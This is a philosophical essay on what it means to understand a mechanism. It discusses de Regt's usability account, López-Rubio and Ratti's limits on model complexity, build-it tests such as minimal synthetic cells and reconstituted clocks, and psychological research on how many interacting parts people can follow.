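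For López-Rubio and Ratti, a chemist who had mastered all this understood the theory but not combustion. De Regt is more lenient about falsehood in general. In his 2015 paper, he argues that scientists often gain understanding from unrealistic or even fictional models, and de Regt and Gijsbers (2017) defend a similar view of false theories in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*.

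He seems right about idealisations. Physicists who treat gas molecules as points know that this is false, but also that it makes little difference at ordinary pressures. For a mechanist, phlogiston theory is a worse falsehood because it attributes combustion to a component that does not exist. A how-actually model has to get the components right, so usability is at most one requirement among several.

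### Skilled operation without insight

If understanding is a skill, it matters which skills count. A technician can follow a supplier's instructions for restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific sequences, and get the right fragments every day without knowing what these enzymes do in bacteria. If an enzyme then fails to cut DNA from a new strain, the technician can only repeat the procedure. A colleague who knows the model of what they do in bacteria suspects that the strain has tagged the sites, which would block the enzyme, and tries DNA from a strain that doesn't tag them.

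Both are skilled, but only the colleague is using a model of restriction. The difference is that the colleague can draw more inferences, including some about situations that no instructions covered. It need not involve a feeling of insight. The notes to a 2025 interview with de Regt on the podcast Brain Inspired describe his kind of understanding as independent of subjective awareness.

*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, including de Regt, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of question. An example of the first is what happens to the rhythm of a weight on a spring if the spring is stiffer, which changes a quantity already in the model. An example of the second is what happens if the spring breaks. Someone who had only memorised the formula could answer the first question but might not be able to answer the second.

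López-Rubio and Ratti also rule out some successful predictions. A biologist with a huge map of protein interactions can predict that removing a highly connected protein will disrupt the network, and experiments may confirm it. They don't think this helps anyone explain the phenomenon, because the biologist still can't trace how the disruption happens.

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez draws on de Regt to define understanding a machine-learning system in terms of how successfully a person uses it. On a loose reading, a doctor who gets reliable diagnoses from a system understands it. The technician's case favours a stricter reading, on which the doctor would also have to anticipate when the system will fail, for example after the hospital buys a different scanner.

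In *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, Siegel argues that no amount of this ability is enough for understanding. He borrows a story from the philosopher David Lewis, who writes a letter of recommendation that gets someone a job. The new employee meets a partner there, and they have children and eventually grandchildren. One account of the grandchildren's existence lists those events. A second gives the letter as the cause and leaves out the steps between, but adds that Lewis admired the candidate's dissertation, that the letter went by post, and that someone on the hiring committee admired Lewis. Siegel says that both accounts let us answer equally many questions about what would have happened if things had been different, yet only the first makes the outcome understandable. He concludes that understanding also requires a particular state of mind, like following how the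 events of a story lead to its ending.

The example shows that counting answers is a poor measure. But someone who had heard only the second account could not say what would have happened if the employee had never met the partner, because that account leaves out the steps between the job and the grandchildren. The usability test is about those steps, so we can use it to explain why the second account is worse without mentioning a state of mind.

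### Ontic and epistemic views

Whether a model has to be usable to explain anything depends on what an explanation is. On the ontic view, which Siegel attributes to Wesley Salmon and Craver, explanations are causal structures in the world, and models merely represent them. For example, a bacterium's enzymes and their arrangement explain why it survives, whether or not anyone knows about them. López-Rubio and Ratti take an epistemic view, on which an explanation is the product of an agent's cognitive abilities, so none exists if no agent can produce one.

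The best argument for the ontic view is that whether an explanation is correct depends on the world, not on human abilities. Suppose a disease damaged everyone's memory so badly that nobody could follow the model of restriction any more. It would be strange to say that the model no longer explained why bacteria survive, since neither the model nor the bacteria had changed.

Páez discusses a related argument about complexity that Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher made in 2021. If a fact follows deductively from a law, it still follows when someone replaces the law with a hundred smaller laws that jointly imply it. The new explanation is harder to understand, but they see no point at which added complexity would stop it from being an explanation.

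Páez answers that this is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, because complicated things have causes, including ones that nobody will ever discover. It is false if "explanation" means a true description that someone can give, because complicated things sometimes have none. But there is a case in between, where a computer might hold a description of a mechanism that is accurate but too long for anyone to follow. That description is more than the causes themselves, and it exists even though nobody can use it. An ontic theorist can say that it represents the explanation correctly.

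Supporters of the epistemic view can reply that the world is not already divided into explanations, because whether a detail such as protein Y's amino acid sequence belongs in one depends on the question a person asks. López-Rubio and Ratti add that a biologist has to construct an explanation by arranging the entities into a causal narrative, rather than find it ready-made in a large data set.

This is a good reason to think that explanation involves somebody's interests, but a weaker reason to think that a person must be able to grasp it. Once someone has asked a question, the facts determine the answer, and some answers may be very long.

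Readers of De Regt disagree about whether he thinks explanation requires intelligibility. Lawler reads him as allowing for explanations that provide no understanding because they lack intelligibility, but Khalifa reads him as saying that scientists need intelligible theories to provide correct explanations. Siegel holds that a model can explain a phenomenon without making anyone understand it.

The dispute is partly about what "explanation" means. Both sides can agree that a model may be accurate but of little use to biologists. Ratti and López-Rubio cite Craver's remark about unwieldy complete descriptions, but Craver can stand by it and keep the ontic view, because the remark is only about descriptions.

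Ratti and López-Rubio's claim about discovery is substantive. Biologists turn a how-possibly model into a how-actually model by using it to plan experiments, and Ratti and López-Rubio argue that nobody can do this with a model too complicated to use. An ontic theorist could accept this and still hold that intelligibility is necessary only for finding and checking an explanation, not for being one. How much this limits science depends on whether people or machines do the finding and checking.

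### Who the user is

Ratti and López-Rubio have in mind a single modeller with an ordinary human memory, whereas De Regt, according to Lawler, is mostly concerned with scientific communities. The difference matters because a community may be able to use a model that none of its members could handle alone. One laboratory might know how a cell controls the amounts of its enzymes, and another how phages copy their DNA. Each can work out how its own part responds to a change and pass on the result. This works if the parts affect each other in only a few ways, but not if almost everything affects everything else, because then no laboratory can work out its part separately.

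It is also unclear how many members of a community have to understand something before the community does. Lawler asks whether one person with access to the explanation would be enough, and finds no answer in de Regt's book. *Valuable Misunderstandings* adds that a community can gain understanding by correcting its members' mistakes, so the group's understanding is not simply the sum of its members' understanding.

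Barman and colleagues think the user could also be a machine. They propose to judge any agent's understanding of a phenomenon with three kinds of questions. What-questions measure how much relevant information the agent has, why-questions measure how well it can explain the phenomenon, and what-if questions measure how many correct inferences it can draw about what would happen under other conditions. To test understanding of restriction, an examiner might ask which sequence an enzyme cuts, why the bacterium's own DNA survives, and what would happen if the cell lost its modification enzyme.

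Barman and colleagues keep all three kinds of question because they want to measure partial understanding. Anyone who can answer the what-if questions can presumably answer the others too. But if the test had only what-if questions, an agent that knows the facts and can't reason about changes would get the same score as one that knows nothing.

Critics object that language models do not work like human brains and so can't understand anything. Barman and colleagues reply that teachers test their students' understanding with exams, not by inspecting their brains. It is also unclear why only one kind of internal machinery could produce understanding. This reply is persuasive if understanding is an ability, as de Regt thinks. Someone like Siegel, who thinks understanding includes a state of mind, would want more evidence than exam results.

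Even on de Regt's view, an exam can mislead, because restriction is standard textbook material and a language model might answer all the questions above from memory. Barman and colleagues recommend questions whose answers are hard to find, as well as what-if questions that nobody can answer yet, to be scored after the experiments are done. Similarly, the *SciPredict* benchmark asks AI systems 405 questions that require them to predict the outcomes of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. A correct prediction is still weaker evidence of understanding than a correct account of the steps leading to the outcome, because a system can predict an outcome, such as the effect of removing a well-connected protein, without explaining it.

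If machines can be users, the epistemic view implies only that *some* agent must be able to use the model, so a model too large for people to use may still explain something. Barman and colleagues also count a person working with a computer model as an agent, whereas Ratti and López-Rubio deny that running a simulation makes a complex model intelligible. To rule out large models, López-Rubio and Ratti must therefore also assume that the agent has to be a human being and that the person's computer isn't part of the agent.

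Biologists have a reason to care about human users in particular, since a machine's understanding is of limited use to them if they can't share it. Krenn and colleagues proposed in 2022 that an AI system has scientific understanding if it can pass that understanding on to a person. In their test, the system teaches a student, and a referee questions both. The system passes if the referee finds no difference in quality between their explanations.

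Barman and colleagues object that a good teacher could fail this test because of a bad student, that a teacher and student who were equally wrong could pass, and that the result would depend on the choice of referee. They suggest testing the teacher separately and giving the student different questions on the same material before and after the lessons. The rise in the student's score would then measure how much understanding the machine had passed on, whatever the machine itself understood.

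## The build-it test

An exam shows what someone can infer from a model, but not whether the model is right. One way to check is to build or change the mechanism and see what happens. Carl Craver and Lindley Darden call this the build-it test in their book *In Search of Mechanisms* (2013). As Ratti and López-Rubio present it, a mechanistic model resembles a recipe. Anyone who combines the ingredients as a cake recipe instructs should get a cake, and anyone who brings a mechanism's parts together as the model describes should get the phenomenon. Altering the recipe should also alter the result as the model predicts. In a passage quoted in *Craver on mechanisms methodology*, Craver and Darden say that in learning how things work "we learn ways to do work with them".

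Most build-it tests in biology are alterations, since nobody makes a bacterium from scratch. In *Creating bacterial strains from genomes that have been cloned and engineered in yeast*, Lartigue and colleagues (2009) wanted to transfer a bacterial genome from yeast, where they had been editing it, into a bacterium. Yeast doesn't add the bacterium's methyl tags, so the model of restriction implies that the recipient's cutting enzyme will destroy the new genome. The model also suggests two remedies, tagging the DNA beforehand or disabling the cutting enzyme, and both worked.

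### Confirming a model and developing one

That experiment used a finished model, and its success is further evidence that the model is correct. Ratti and López-Rubio hold that a model explains more if the changes it suggests are more precise. Many false models predict that interfering with these enzymes will affect resistance, but it is much harder to predict by luck that tagging these sites will let the genome survive.

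The test can also help to finish a model. Ratti and López-Rubio imagine biologists who know only that phage-resistant bacteria produce two particular enzymes. Their first model is little more than the idea that the enzymes have something to do with resistance, but that is enough to suggest experiments. If they disable the first enzyme, phages get in and the cell stays healthy. If they disable the second, the cell's own DNA falls apart. The first enzyme therefore seems to attack DNA, and the second seems to protect the cell from something. If they disable both, phages can infect the cell but it survives, so the second enzyme must have been protecting it from the first.

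Each experiment in this sequence depends on the result of the one before. To choose a useful change, the biologists need a rough idea of what the parts might be doing, and they revise that idea when they see the result.

López-Rubio and Ratti describe two kinds of model that cannot guide anyone in this way. One lists the parts without explaining how they affect each other. The other gets the organisation right but the parts wrong, so the experimenter doesn't know what to modify. For example, a diagram in which "something tags the DNA and something else cuts it" is correct about restriction, but it doesn't identify which parts to disable.

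They go a little too far in saying that a catalogue gives no instructions. The imaginary biologists started with little more than two names, and they could still disable each enzyme in turn. But a catalogue doesn't include a prediction of what will happen. That hardly matters with two enzymes, because there are only three combinations to disable, but nobody could try every combination from a long list of genes.

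### Earlier versions of the idea

The best-known statement of the idea is a line the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard when he died in 1988: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." He was probably thinking of theoretical physics, where he liked to derive results for himself, since another line on the board was about knowing how to solve every problem that had been solved. Synthetic biologists took the remark more literally. In 2010, Craig Venter's team wrote a version of it into the DNA of a bacterium with a synthetic genome, but they misquoted him and had to correct it later.

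Computer scientists have a similar motto: if you cannot build it, you do not understand it. *Agre on minds and hands* quotes Jethro Masis, who finds the motto in the work of the computer scientist Philip Agre.

The philosopher of mind Dretske (2000) gives the most careful version of the test in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works*. He says that he believes his title but can't specify the sense in which it is true. A person may understand how something works but be unable to build it because the materials are unavailable or too expensive, because the person is clumsy, or because building it is illegal. Dretske wanted to know how to make something that thinks out of parts that don't. He therefore ruled out recipes that include the thing to be made, such as a recipe for a mind that has a smaller mind as an ingredient.

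### Building without understanding

Dretske did not think building something was enough to understand it. His son once assembled a television from a kit by following the manual, and learned almost nothing about how televisions work. Someone else had designed the kit and presumably understood it. A harder case would be something built successfully that nobody understands.

*Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome* (Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, 2016) describes a cell that biologists built to be so simple that they could find out what every gene in it did. They started from a synthetic copy of the 901-gene genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that lives in animals. They used the scientific literature and experiments that disrupted genes at random to decide which genes the cell could do without. Their first design, with 471 genes, failed.

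Better disruption experiments showed why. The cell needed 240 genes and didn't need 432, but losing any one of another 229 slowed its growth, in some cases severely. Redundancy was also a problem, because two genes that can do the same essential job both look dispensable when disrupted one at a time.

After three more rounds of design and testing, the team had a cell that grew and divided. Its genome contained 473 genes, only two more than the failed design. The team could not say exactly what 149 of them did. According to *Environmental conditions shape the nature of a minimal bacterial genome* (2019), biologists knew something general about 84 of these genes, such as that the protein sits in a membrane, but did not know even that much about the other 65. Biologists have since identified many of the functions, but about 15% of the genes remain unexplained, according to *Minimal organism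 JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides* (2026). The paper uses computational methods to predict the functions of about a quarter of the unexplained proteins.

The team could also alter the recipe to some extent, which one could argue is a better test of understanding than following it. The first minimal cells grew into long filaments and odd bubbles, and *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019) reports that a different design for one segment of the genome restored a more regular shape. Pelletier and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic requirements for cell division in a genomically minimal cell*, traced the improvement to seven genes, only two of which had a known role in cell division. So a biologist who does not know what most of these genes do can still correctly predict that cells without them will be misshapen.

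The recipe also breaks Dretske's rule, because one of the ingredients for the cell was another cell. A genome does nothing by itself, so Hutchison and colleagues put theirs into a living cell of a related species, which then lost its own genome. The experiment tested a claim about which genes are enough, given everything else that a working cell provides. The claim passed, but it did not explain how the genes keep a cell alive.

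Learned models have also produced successful builds. *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion* (Watson, Juergens and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network trained to remove random noise from known protein structures. Given pure noise and a target molecule, the network gradually turns the noise into the outline of a new protein that should fit the target. A second network then chooses a sequence of amino acids that should fold into that outline. The team made 95 designs for each of five targets, and 19% bound to their targets. An image of one design bound to an influenza virus protein matched the intended structure almost exactly.

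Learned models can design things quite different from what nature already contains. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a model called ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein. The protein glowed, although its sequence was only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein.

The predicted structure of each design is a small, usable mechanistic model of binding. It shows which parts of the new protein touch the target, so a biochemist can work out that changing an amino acid there would probably weaken the binding. It doesn't explain why the sequence folds into that shape. The networks evidently contain a lot of information about folding, but designers can use them without extracting it. They make dozens of designs and test them to find out which ones work.

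Someone can build a thing without understanding it, because they can find a working recipe by trial and error or have a computer find one. To understand it, they have to know *why* the recipe works.

### Explaining what nobody can build

López-Rubio and Ratti treat successful prediction as necessary for a mechanistic explanation, and want to measure that success by "material and concrete interventions" that researchers can already carry out. Astronomy is an obvious problem for this requirement. Physicists explain that the Sun shines because hydrogen fuses into helium in its core, but nobody can build a star or switch off part of one.

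Researchers can test a model of the Sun without building a star. They can measure some of the relevant nuclear reactions in laboratories and compare the Sun with other stars, which differ in mass, age and composition much as an experimenter might have wanted. The model implies that a star with ten times the Sun's mass will be thousands of times brighter and will use up its fuel far sooner. Astronomers can check this against clusters of stars that formed at about the same time, where the most massive ones have already burned out.

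Even in molecular biology, which López-Rubio and Ratti are writing about, the requirement seems to confuse being an explanation with having been tested. They could limit it to that field, since biologists can usually intervene and so have little excuse for not doing so. But suppose someone had guessed the whole mechanism of restriction before anyone could purify an enzyme. The guess would have been poorly supported, but it is hard to see why it would have started to explain resistance only when laboratories acquired the right equipment.

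To avoid the problem, we can require only that the model specify what would change if some part were different, whether or not anybody can make the change. The fusion model easily meets this weaker requirement, and so would the lucky guess and Dretske's clumsy or penniless builder. But this is the usability test from the previous section, which measures what a person can infer from the model, and is hardly a test of building any more. Building something then provides evidence that the inferences are true, and where nobody can build, other evidence may do as well.

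### What a copy has to match

A working build may reveal little about how the original works, even if its maker understands exactly why the build works, because two systems can do the same thing in different ways. Elowitz and Leibler (2000), in *A synthetic oscillatory network of transcriptional regulators*, put three genes into *E. coli*, arranged in a ring so that each switched off the next. The cells glowed and dimmed over a period of hours, roughly as intended. This showed that such a ring can keep a rhythm, but not that any natural clock is built that way. The cyanobacterial clock, for example, uses three Kai proteins and is not a ring of three genes.

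Evolution has also produced different mechanisms for the same result. Newman, reviewing *In Search of Mechanisms*, objects that Craver and Darden neglect this. Some insects form all their body segments at once, others form them one after another, and others combine the two, with little visible difference in the outcome. More than 20 species of *Caenorhabditis* worms have the same anatomy, although corresponding genes have taken on different roles in building it. A perfect model of one species could thus be false of a related one. Newman concludes that the details of the mechanisms seem less important than the forms they produce. A mechanist could accept the examples but conclude only that a model needs to specify the species it is about.

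Simulations raise the same problem, since a programmer can adjust them until they behave correctly. Zednik's *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation* discusses a simulated worm that Izquierdo and Lockery made in 2010. The real worm, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons and finds food by following chemicals to their source. Izquierdo and Lockery gave the simulated worm a few sensory and motor neurons and none of the neurons that connect them in the real animal. They then used an algorithm modelled on evolution to adjust the connections until the worm steered properly. Zednik treats the result as a possible mechanism. It narrows the search by showing which arrangements could produce the behaviour, but researchers still have to examine the real worm to find out how it steers.

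A copy is better evidence if it contains the same parts as the original and responds in the same way when someone alters them. Nakajima and colleagues (2005), in *Reconstitution of circadian oscillation of cyanobacterial KaiC phosphorylation in vitro*, made such a copy of the cyanobacterial clock. They mixed the three Kai proteins with ATP in a test tube, and KaiC gained and lost phosphate groups in a cycle of about 24 hours. Mutant versions of KaiC that make the clock run fast or slow in living cells changed the rhythm in the test tube in the same way. An unrelated mechanism might happen to have a 24-hour cycle, but it would be unlikely to speed up and slow down with the same mutations.

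How closely the built system must match the original depends on the phenomenon being explained. The capacitor circuit described earlier copies the feed-forward loop well enough to explain why that pattern of connections produces a delay, but it wouldn't help someone work out which protein to target with a drug.

### A radio and a microprocessor

The build-it test evaluates a model by what someone can do with it. Two papers use a related idea to evaluate the methods biologists use to develop models. They apply those methods to a machine with a design that engineers already know, and assess whether the results would help anyone understand or repair it.

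Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells die, proposed the first as a joke with a serious purpose in *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002). He imagines biologists who are given identical working radios and have to work out how to fix a broken one. They sort the parts by colour and shape, then remove them one at a time or shoot metal particles at the radios to see what stops the music. Somebody finds a wire that the radio can't play without, and it leads to a long metal rod, which they name the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then shows that the radio can play without the rod but not without a different object, made of graphite. Years of controversy end when somebody discovers a switch that determines which of the two the radio needs.

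An engineer would recognise two aerials and a switch between wavebands. The biologists have found real parts and real dependencies, but Lazebnik doubts that they could repair the radio. The fault may be in a component that looks normal but has the wrong setting, and a diagram of labelled shapes and arrows doesn't show settings. He recommends that biologists adopt a formal language, similar to an engineer's circuit diagram, that is quantitative enough to calculate with.

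A thought experiment can't show that the methods fail, because its author decides what the biologists find. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording actually ran the experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They used the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor found in early home computers. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip in detail and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and their connections that was accurate enough to run games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulation as a brain and three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviour. They could record every transistor at every moment, which no neuroscientist can do with a human brain's neurons.

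They first disabled each transistor in turn, as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of the brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining few hundred stopped only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, which one game happens to need in a way that the others don't, so it would be a mistake to call one of them a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

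Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the pixel being displayed, much as some neurons in the visual system respond to light, but this revealed nothing useful about what the transistors were for. Averaging the activity over regions of the chip produced rhythms like those in brain recordings. A technique for finding a few patterns behind a large amount of activity did better and picked out the processor's clock signal, among other things. But none of the methods led to an engineer's description of the chip as a few registers that hold numbers, a unit that does arithmetic, and circuitry that reads each instruction and sends signals to the rest.

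The comparison is a little unfair to neuroscientists. A method that fails on a processor might still work on a brain. Three games are also a very small range of behaviour, and each involves nearly everything the chip can do. An investigator would probably learn more by running much simpler programs, perhaps a single instruction at a time. Jonas and Kording suggest that researchers try out their methods on systems like this one before relying on them, and don't claim that neuroscience is hopeless.

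The simulation passes the build-it test by any ordinary standard. It was built from a complete list of parts and connections, it plays the games, and it correctly shows what happens when a transistor fails. Yet a person who had only the list would not understand how the chip works. They would also need to know how the transistors form larger components, and adding transistors or connections to the list would not supply that knowledge.

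### What follows from a pass or a failure

How much a pass supports a model depends on what else would have produced the same result. Let *M* be the model, *R* a rival and *E* the event that the build works as *M* predicts. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(R\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid R)}\times\frac{P(M)}{P(R)}$$

so a pass multiplies the odds in favour of *M* by the first fraction on the right. If the rival predicts the result just as confidently, the fraction is 1 and the pass is worthless as evidence between them. This is why a glowing ring of genes says nothing about which mechanism cyanobacteria use.

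The Kai experiment was more informative, because many biologists had thought that daily clocks needed genes to switch on and off in a loop, and the test tube contained no genes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the experiment had a 50% chance of working if the proteins alone can keep time, since such experiments are difficult, and a 1% chance if they can't. Then its success multiplies by 50 the odds that the proteins alone can keep time. Failure would have had a 50% chance in the first case and a 99% chance in the second, so it would have only about halved those odds.

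This fits badly with some synthetic biologists' enthusiasm for failure. *Synthesis as a route to knowledge*, which describes attempts to make a genetic system out of molecules other than DNA and RNA, argues that when theory is inadequate, synthesis fails "in a way that cannot be ignored". That is an advantage over experiments whose awkward results a scientist can quietly discard. But a failure that nobody can ignore may still have nothing to do with the theory. When Venter's team was making its first synthetic *M. mycoides* genome, the design was fine, but a single lethal mutation in the copy, which was about a million DNA letters long, stopped it from working.

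Builders can address this problem by making and testing the thing in sections. Hutchison and colleagues divided their minimal genome into eight segments and tested each one in a cell whose other seven segments came from the older, working genome. Seven of the eight segments in the first design failed, and cells with the eighth grew poorly. One bad segment might have been an accident, but so many suggested a flaw in how the team had chosen the genes.

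## How many interacting parts a person can follow

Testing a genome in eight segments also makes the results easier to think about, since nobody can keep track of 473 genes at once. Craver raises the same worry when he admits that ideally complete descriptions would be unwieldy and "utterly unilluminating to human beings". He says people can store and recall only so much detail and have trouble keeping track of many complex interactions at once. Notes and databases can store the detail, but the usability test requires people to keep track of the interactions, and Craver only asserts that this is difficult. Ratti and López-Rubio try to support the claim with experiments on how people reason about machines.

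### Following a chain of parts

The experiments come mainly from the psychologist Mary Hegarty, who studies how people work out from a still diagram how a machine will move. Hegarty and Sims (1994), in *Individual differences in mental animation during mechanical reasoning*, showed students a drawing of a rope that ran around several pulleys to a weight. The drawing had a sentence above it, such as "The upper left pulley turns counterclockwise", and the students had to decide whether the sentence would be true if somebody pulled the free end of the rope. Some sentences described the motion of a part near the pulled end, in the middle or at the far end. Others described only the arrangement, such as which pulley hung from the ceiling, so the students could check them without imagining any motion.

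On one of the two pulley systems, students took an average of 7.1 seconds to judge a motion near the start of the chain, 8.7 seconds in the middle and 11.1 seconds at the end. They took about five seconds to judge sentences about the arrangement, wherever the part was. In earlier experiments, Hegarty had tracked people's eyes and found that they looked at the part in question and the parts before it in the chain, but seldom at the parts after it. She concluded that people infer the motion of one part, then use it to infer the motion of the next, rather than picturing the whole machine moving at once.

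Accuracy depended heavily on the person. Hegarty and Sims chose 33 students who scored either high or low on a paper-folding test of spatial ability. The low scorers made errors on 2% of the motions at the start of the chain, 8% in the middle and 42% at the end, where guessing would have produced 50%. The high scorers made errors on fewer than 3% of all items and did no worse at the end. Because the study left out students with middling scores, the contrast looks sharper than it would in an ordinary class. The pulley systems were also too short to show where the high scorers would begin to fail.

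Memory seems to limit how many interacting parts a person can follow. In *Mental animation in the visuospatial sketchpad*, Sims and Hegarty (1997) had people solve problems that required imagining motion while remembering either a pattern of dots or a list of letters. The problems interfered more with memory for the dots than for the letters, which suggests that imagining motion uses the same limited store as remembering where things are.

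In *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025), Halely Balaban and Tomer Ullman report an even tighter limit with much simpler objects. Across nine experiments, 313 people watched bouncing balls vanish and had to continue the motion in their minds. People judged fairly accurately when a single ball would land. With two balls, their answers fitted a model that moves one ball at a time better than a model that moves both together. Strong cues that the balls belonged together helped, but did not remove the limit. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025), Balaban and Ullman had expected people to manage three or four balls, and offering participants money made no difference.

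Ratti and López-Rubio conclude that as a person works through a large diagram, earlier inferences fade to make room for later ones. They quote Hegarty's statement in *Capacity Limits in Mechanical Reasoning* that as more components enter memory, "the activation of all items is degraded". That statement describes a computer program she wrote to imitate people, and her next step with the program weakens their conclusion.

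The program works out the motion of two pulleys, a weight and five stretches of rope. Each part in its memory has an activation between 0 and 1, and the program can use a part only if its activation is at least 0.5. When Hegarty capped the total activation at 3, the program spread it over too many parts and stopped before reaching the weight, much as the low scorers made mistakes near the end of the chain. With a cap of 4, it finished. It also finished with a cap of 3 after she added rules that cleared a part from memory once it was no longer needed for any inference.

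So the program is limited by how many results it needs at the same time, which can stay small however many parts there are. By this reasoning, each step in a chain of 100 parts would be no harder than each step in a chain of eight. Length would still matter, because errors accumulate. Someone who gets each link right 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 links without a mistake.

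People can also use a rule instead of imagining the motion. Hegarty notes that people who solve a few problems about a row of interlocking gears realise that every other gear turns the same way. They can then work out the direction of the hundredth gear as easily as that of the fourth. Munoz Rubke et al. (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, give the similar rule that an uncrossed belt turns both of its pulleys in the same direction. They warn that such shortcuts can mislead people about less intuitive systems.

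### Variables that depend on one another

A chain lets people think about two neighbouring parts and ignore the rest. *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford and colleagues, 2005) describes a task designed to make ignoring parts difficult. Thirty academics and graduate students who were used to reading bar graphs were given graphs of invented data and asked to complete a verbal description of each graph.

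Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and more strongly for carrot cakes than for chocolate cakes. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on flavour. In a three-way interaction, the difference between carrot and chocolate depends on whether the cakes are iced. In a four-way interaction, that three-way pattern depends on whether the cakes are rich or low in fat. Each new variable doubles the number of bars in the graph, so Halford and colleagues compared one three-way problem with two two-way problems, and one four-way problem with two three-way problems, to keep the amount of material about the same.

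The participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and on five-way interactions they did no better than chance. A typical comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back" (University of Queensland, 2005). Halford and colleagues conclude that people can relate at most about four variables to one another at once.

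In *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, Du and Sun (2022) reused the task with 86 students, most of whom knew little about interactions beforehand. They gave each student two problems of each kind. Sixty-three students got both three-way problems right, compared with 50 for the four-way problems. This confirms the decline, although 50 is still far more than the five or so expected from guessing among four options. Du and Sun did not include five-way interactions, so they did not test the claim that people fail completely at five.

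Halford's limit applies to mechanisms in which several parts jointly determine what another part does. Suppose five proteins control a gene, and each is either present or absent. If each protein adds or subtracts a fixed amount of activity, a biologist can consider them one at a time. But if the effect of each depends on which others are present, there may be no description shorter than a list of all 32 combinations. A mechanism with only six components could therefore be harder to follow than a chain of 100.

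### Counting links and grouping parts

Ratti and López-Rubio measure a model's complexity by the number of components its user has to coordinate. The number of possible links, *n*(*n* − 1), is 20 for five components, 9,900 for 100, and about 400 million for 20,000, which is roughly the number of human protein-coding genes. At ten seconds per link, considering every possible link would take just over three minutes for five components, more than 27 hours for 100, and about 127 years for 20,000.

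Most of the possible links in a real system do not exist, but somebody still has to find out which ones do. The count falls sharply if the components form groups. Suppose 100 components fall into ten groups of ten, and each group affects the others only as a whole. There are then 90 possible links inside each group and 90 between groups:

$$10 \times 90 + 90 = 990$$

That is a tenth of the original number. In a large system, grouping the groups as well reduces the number much further. Putting 20,000 components into groups of ten, those groups into larger groups of ten, and so on, cuts the total from 400 million to about 200,000. No single diagram would have to show more than ten components.

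Herbert Simon, whose watchmakers appeared earlier, called systems of roughly this kind "nearly decomposable", with "nearly" allowing for weak links between members of different groups. One of his examples is a building whose well-insulated rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat spreads quickly between the cubicles in a room and slowly between rooms. One can therefore study each room on its own over a few minutes, and predict how the rooms affect each other over a day from their average temperatures alone.

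This reduction in links depends on having a quantity, such as an average temperature, that sums up a whole group. If particular members of one group act on particular members of another, those links have to be counted individually. Suppose two components in each group of ten can affect, and be affected by, their counterparts in the other groups. These 20 components allow 360 links between groups, which brings the total to 1,260. If all ten components in each group can do so, the total is 9,900 again, and grouping changes only how the diagram is arranged.

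Even a good group hides how its parts are related. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's ideas to planning, gives the example of velocity. Velocity is a relation between distance and time, but a driver can read it as a single number from a dial. This is easier, but to work out how velocity would change if the same journey took longer, the driver has to go back to distance and time.

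A biologist may treat a group of proteins as one component. If a drug blocks one of those proteins, the biologist has to examine the proteins individually to work out how the group's overall output changes, then treat the group as one component again to follow the effect on other groups. This takes several steps, but each may be small enough to manage. A mechanism with thousands of parts can therefore still pass the usability test if its groups are nearly independent. Ratti and López-Rubio mention that some cancer biologists study networks of grouped molecules, but they leave open whether that amounts to mechanistic explanation.

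Some systems don't divide up this way. Hegarty says that people cannot work through every mechanical problem piece by piece, and that success on the problems they can't work through this way depends especially on spatial ability. Grouping therefore answers Craver's worry only for some large mechanisms.

### Diagrams and simulations

Hegarty's students mostly worked in their heads, but a biologist can draw. Bechtel points out in *Diagrammatic Reasoning* that people can reason with a physical diagram in ways they can't with an imagined one. In an experiment Hegarty describes, she and a colleague let some people write on the pulley diagrams, for example by drawing an arrow on each part once they knew which way it moved. Only about half did so, but among those with low spatial ability, the note-takers made fewer errors. The notes could have helped, since an arrow stays on the paper while a person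 works out how the next pulley moves. But the note-takers had chosen to write, so they may have differed from the others in other ways too.

Ratti and López-Rubio accept that people store intermediate results outside their heads, but they maintain that in very large systems the earlier inferences will degrade even with a computer simulation. Hegarty's work doesn't support this, because the fading she describes happens in working memory, and writing down a result can prevent it. The better objection to diagrams is that following thousands of arrows takes a long time, and that a diagram does not show how to combine five influences on one component.

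A simulation can combine the interacting parts. Ratti and López-Rubio reply that a simulation may show that a complex model could produce the phenomenon, but that no human could anticipate how changing one step would affect all the others. This is true of someone who only watches the simulation reproduce the phenomenon. But a person can also disable a component in the simulation to predict what would happen if it failed, before doing the experiment. If the model is accurate, such predictions are enough to plan a build-it test.

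The user might still not know why the prediction is true. The simulation can help with that too, because the user can record every component between the cause and the effect, or hold one fixed to see whether the effect still occurs. If 95 of 100 components make no difference, the other five may be few enough to draw and follow. Ratti and López-Rubio grant that simulation may increase the number of components people can handle. It may not, because the effect may travel by hundreds of routes that each matter a little.

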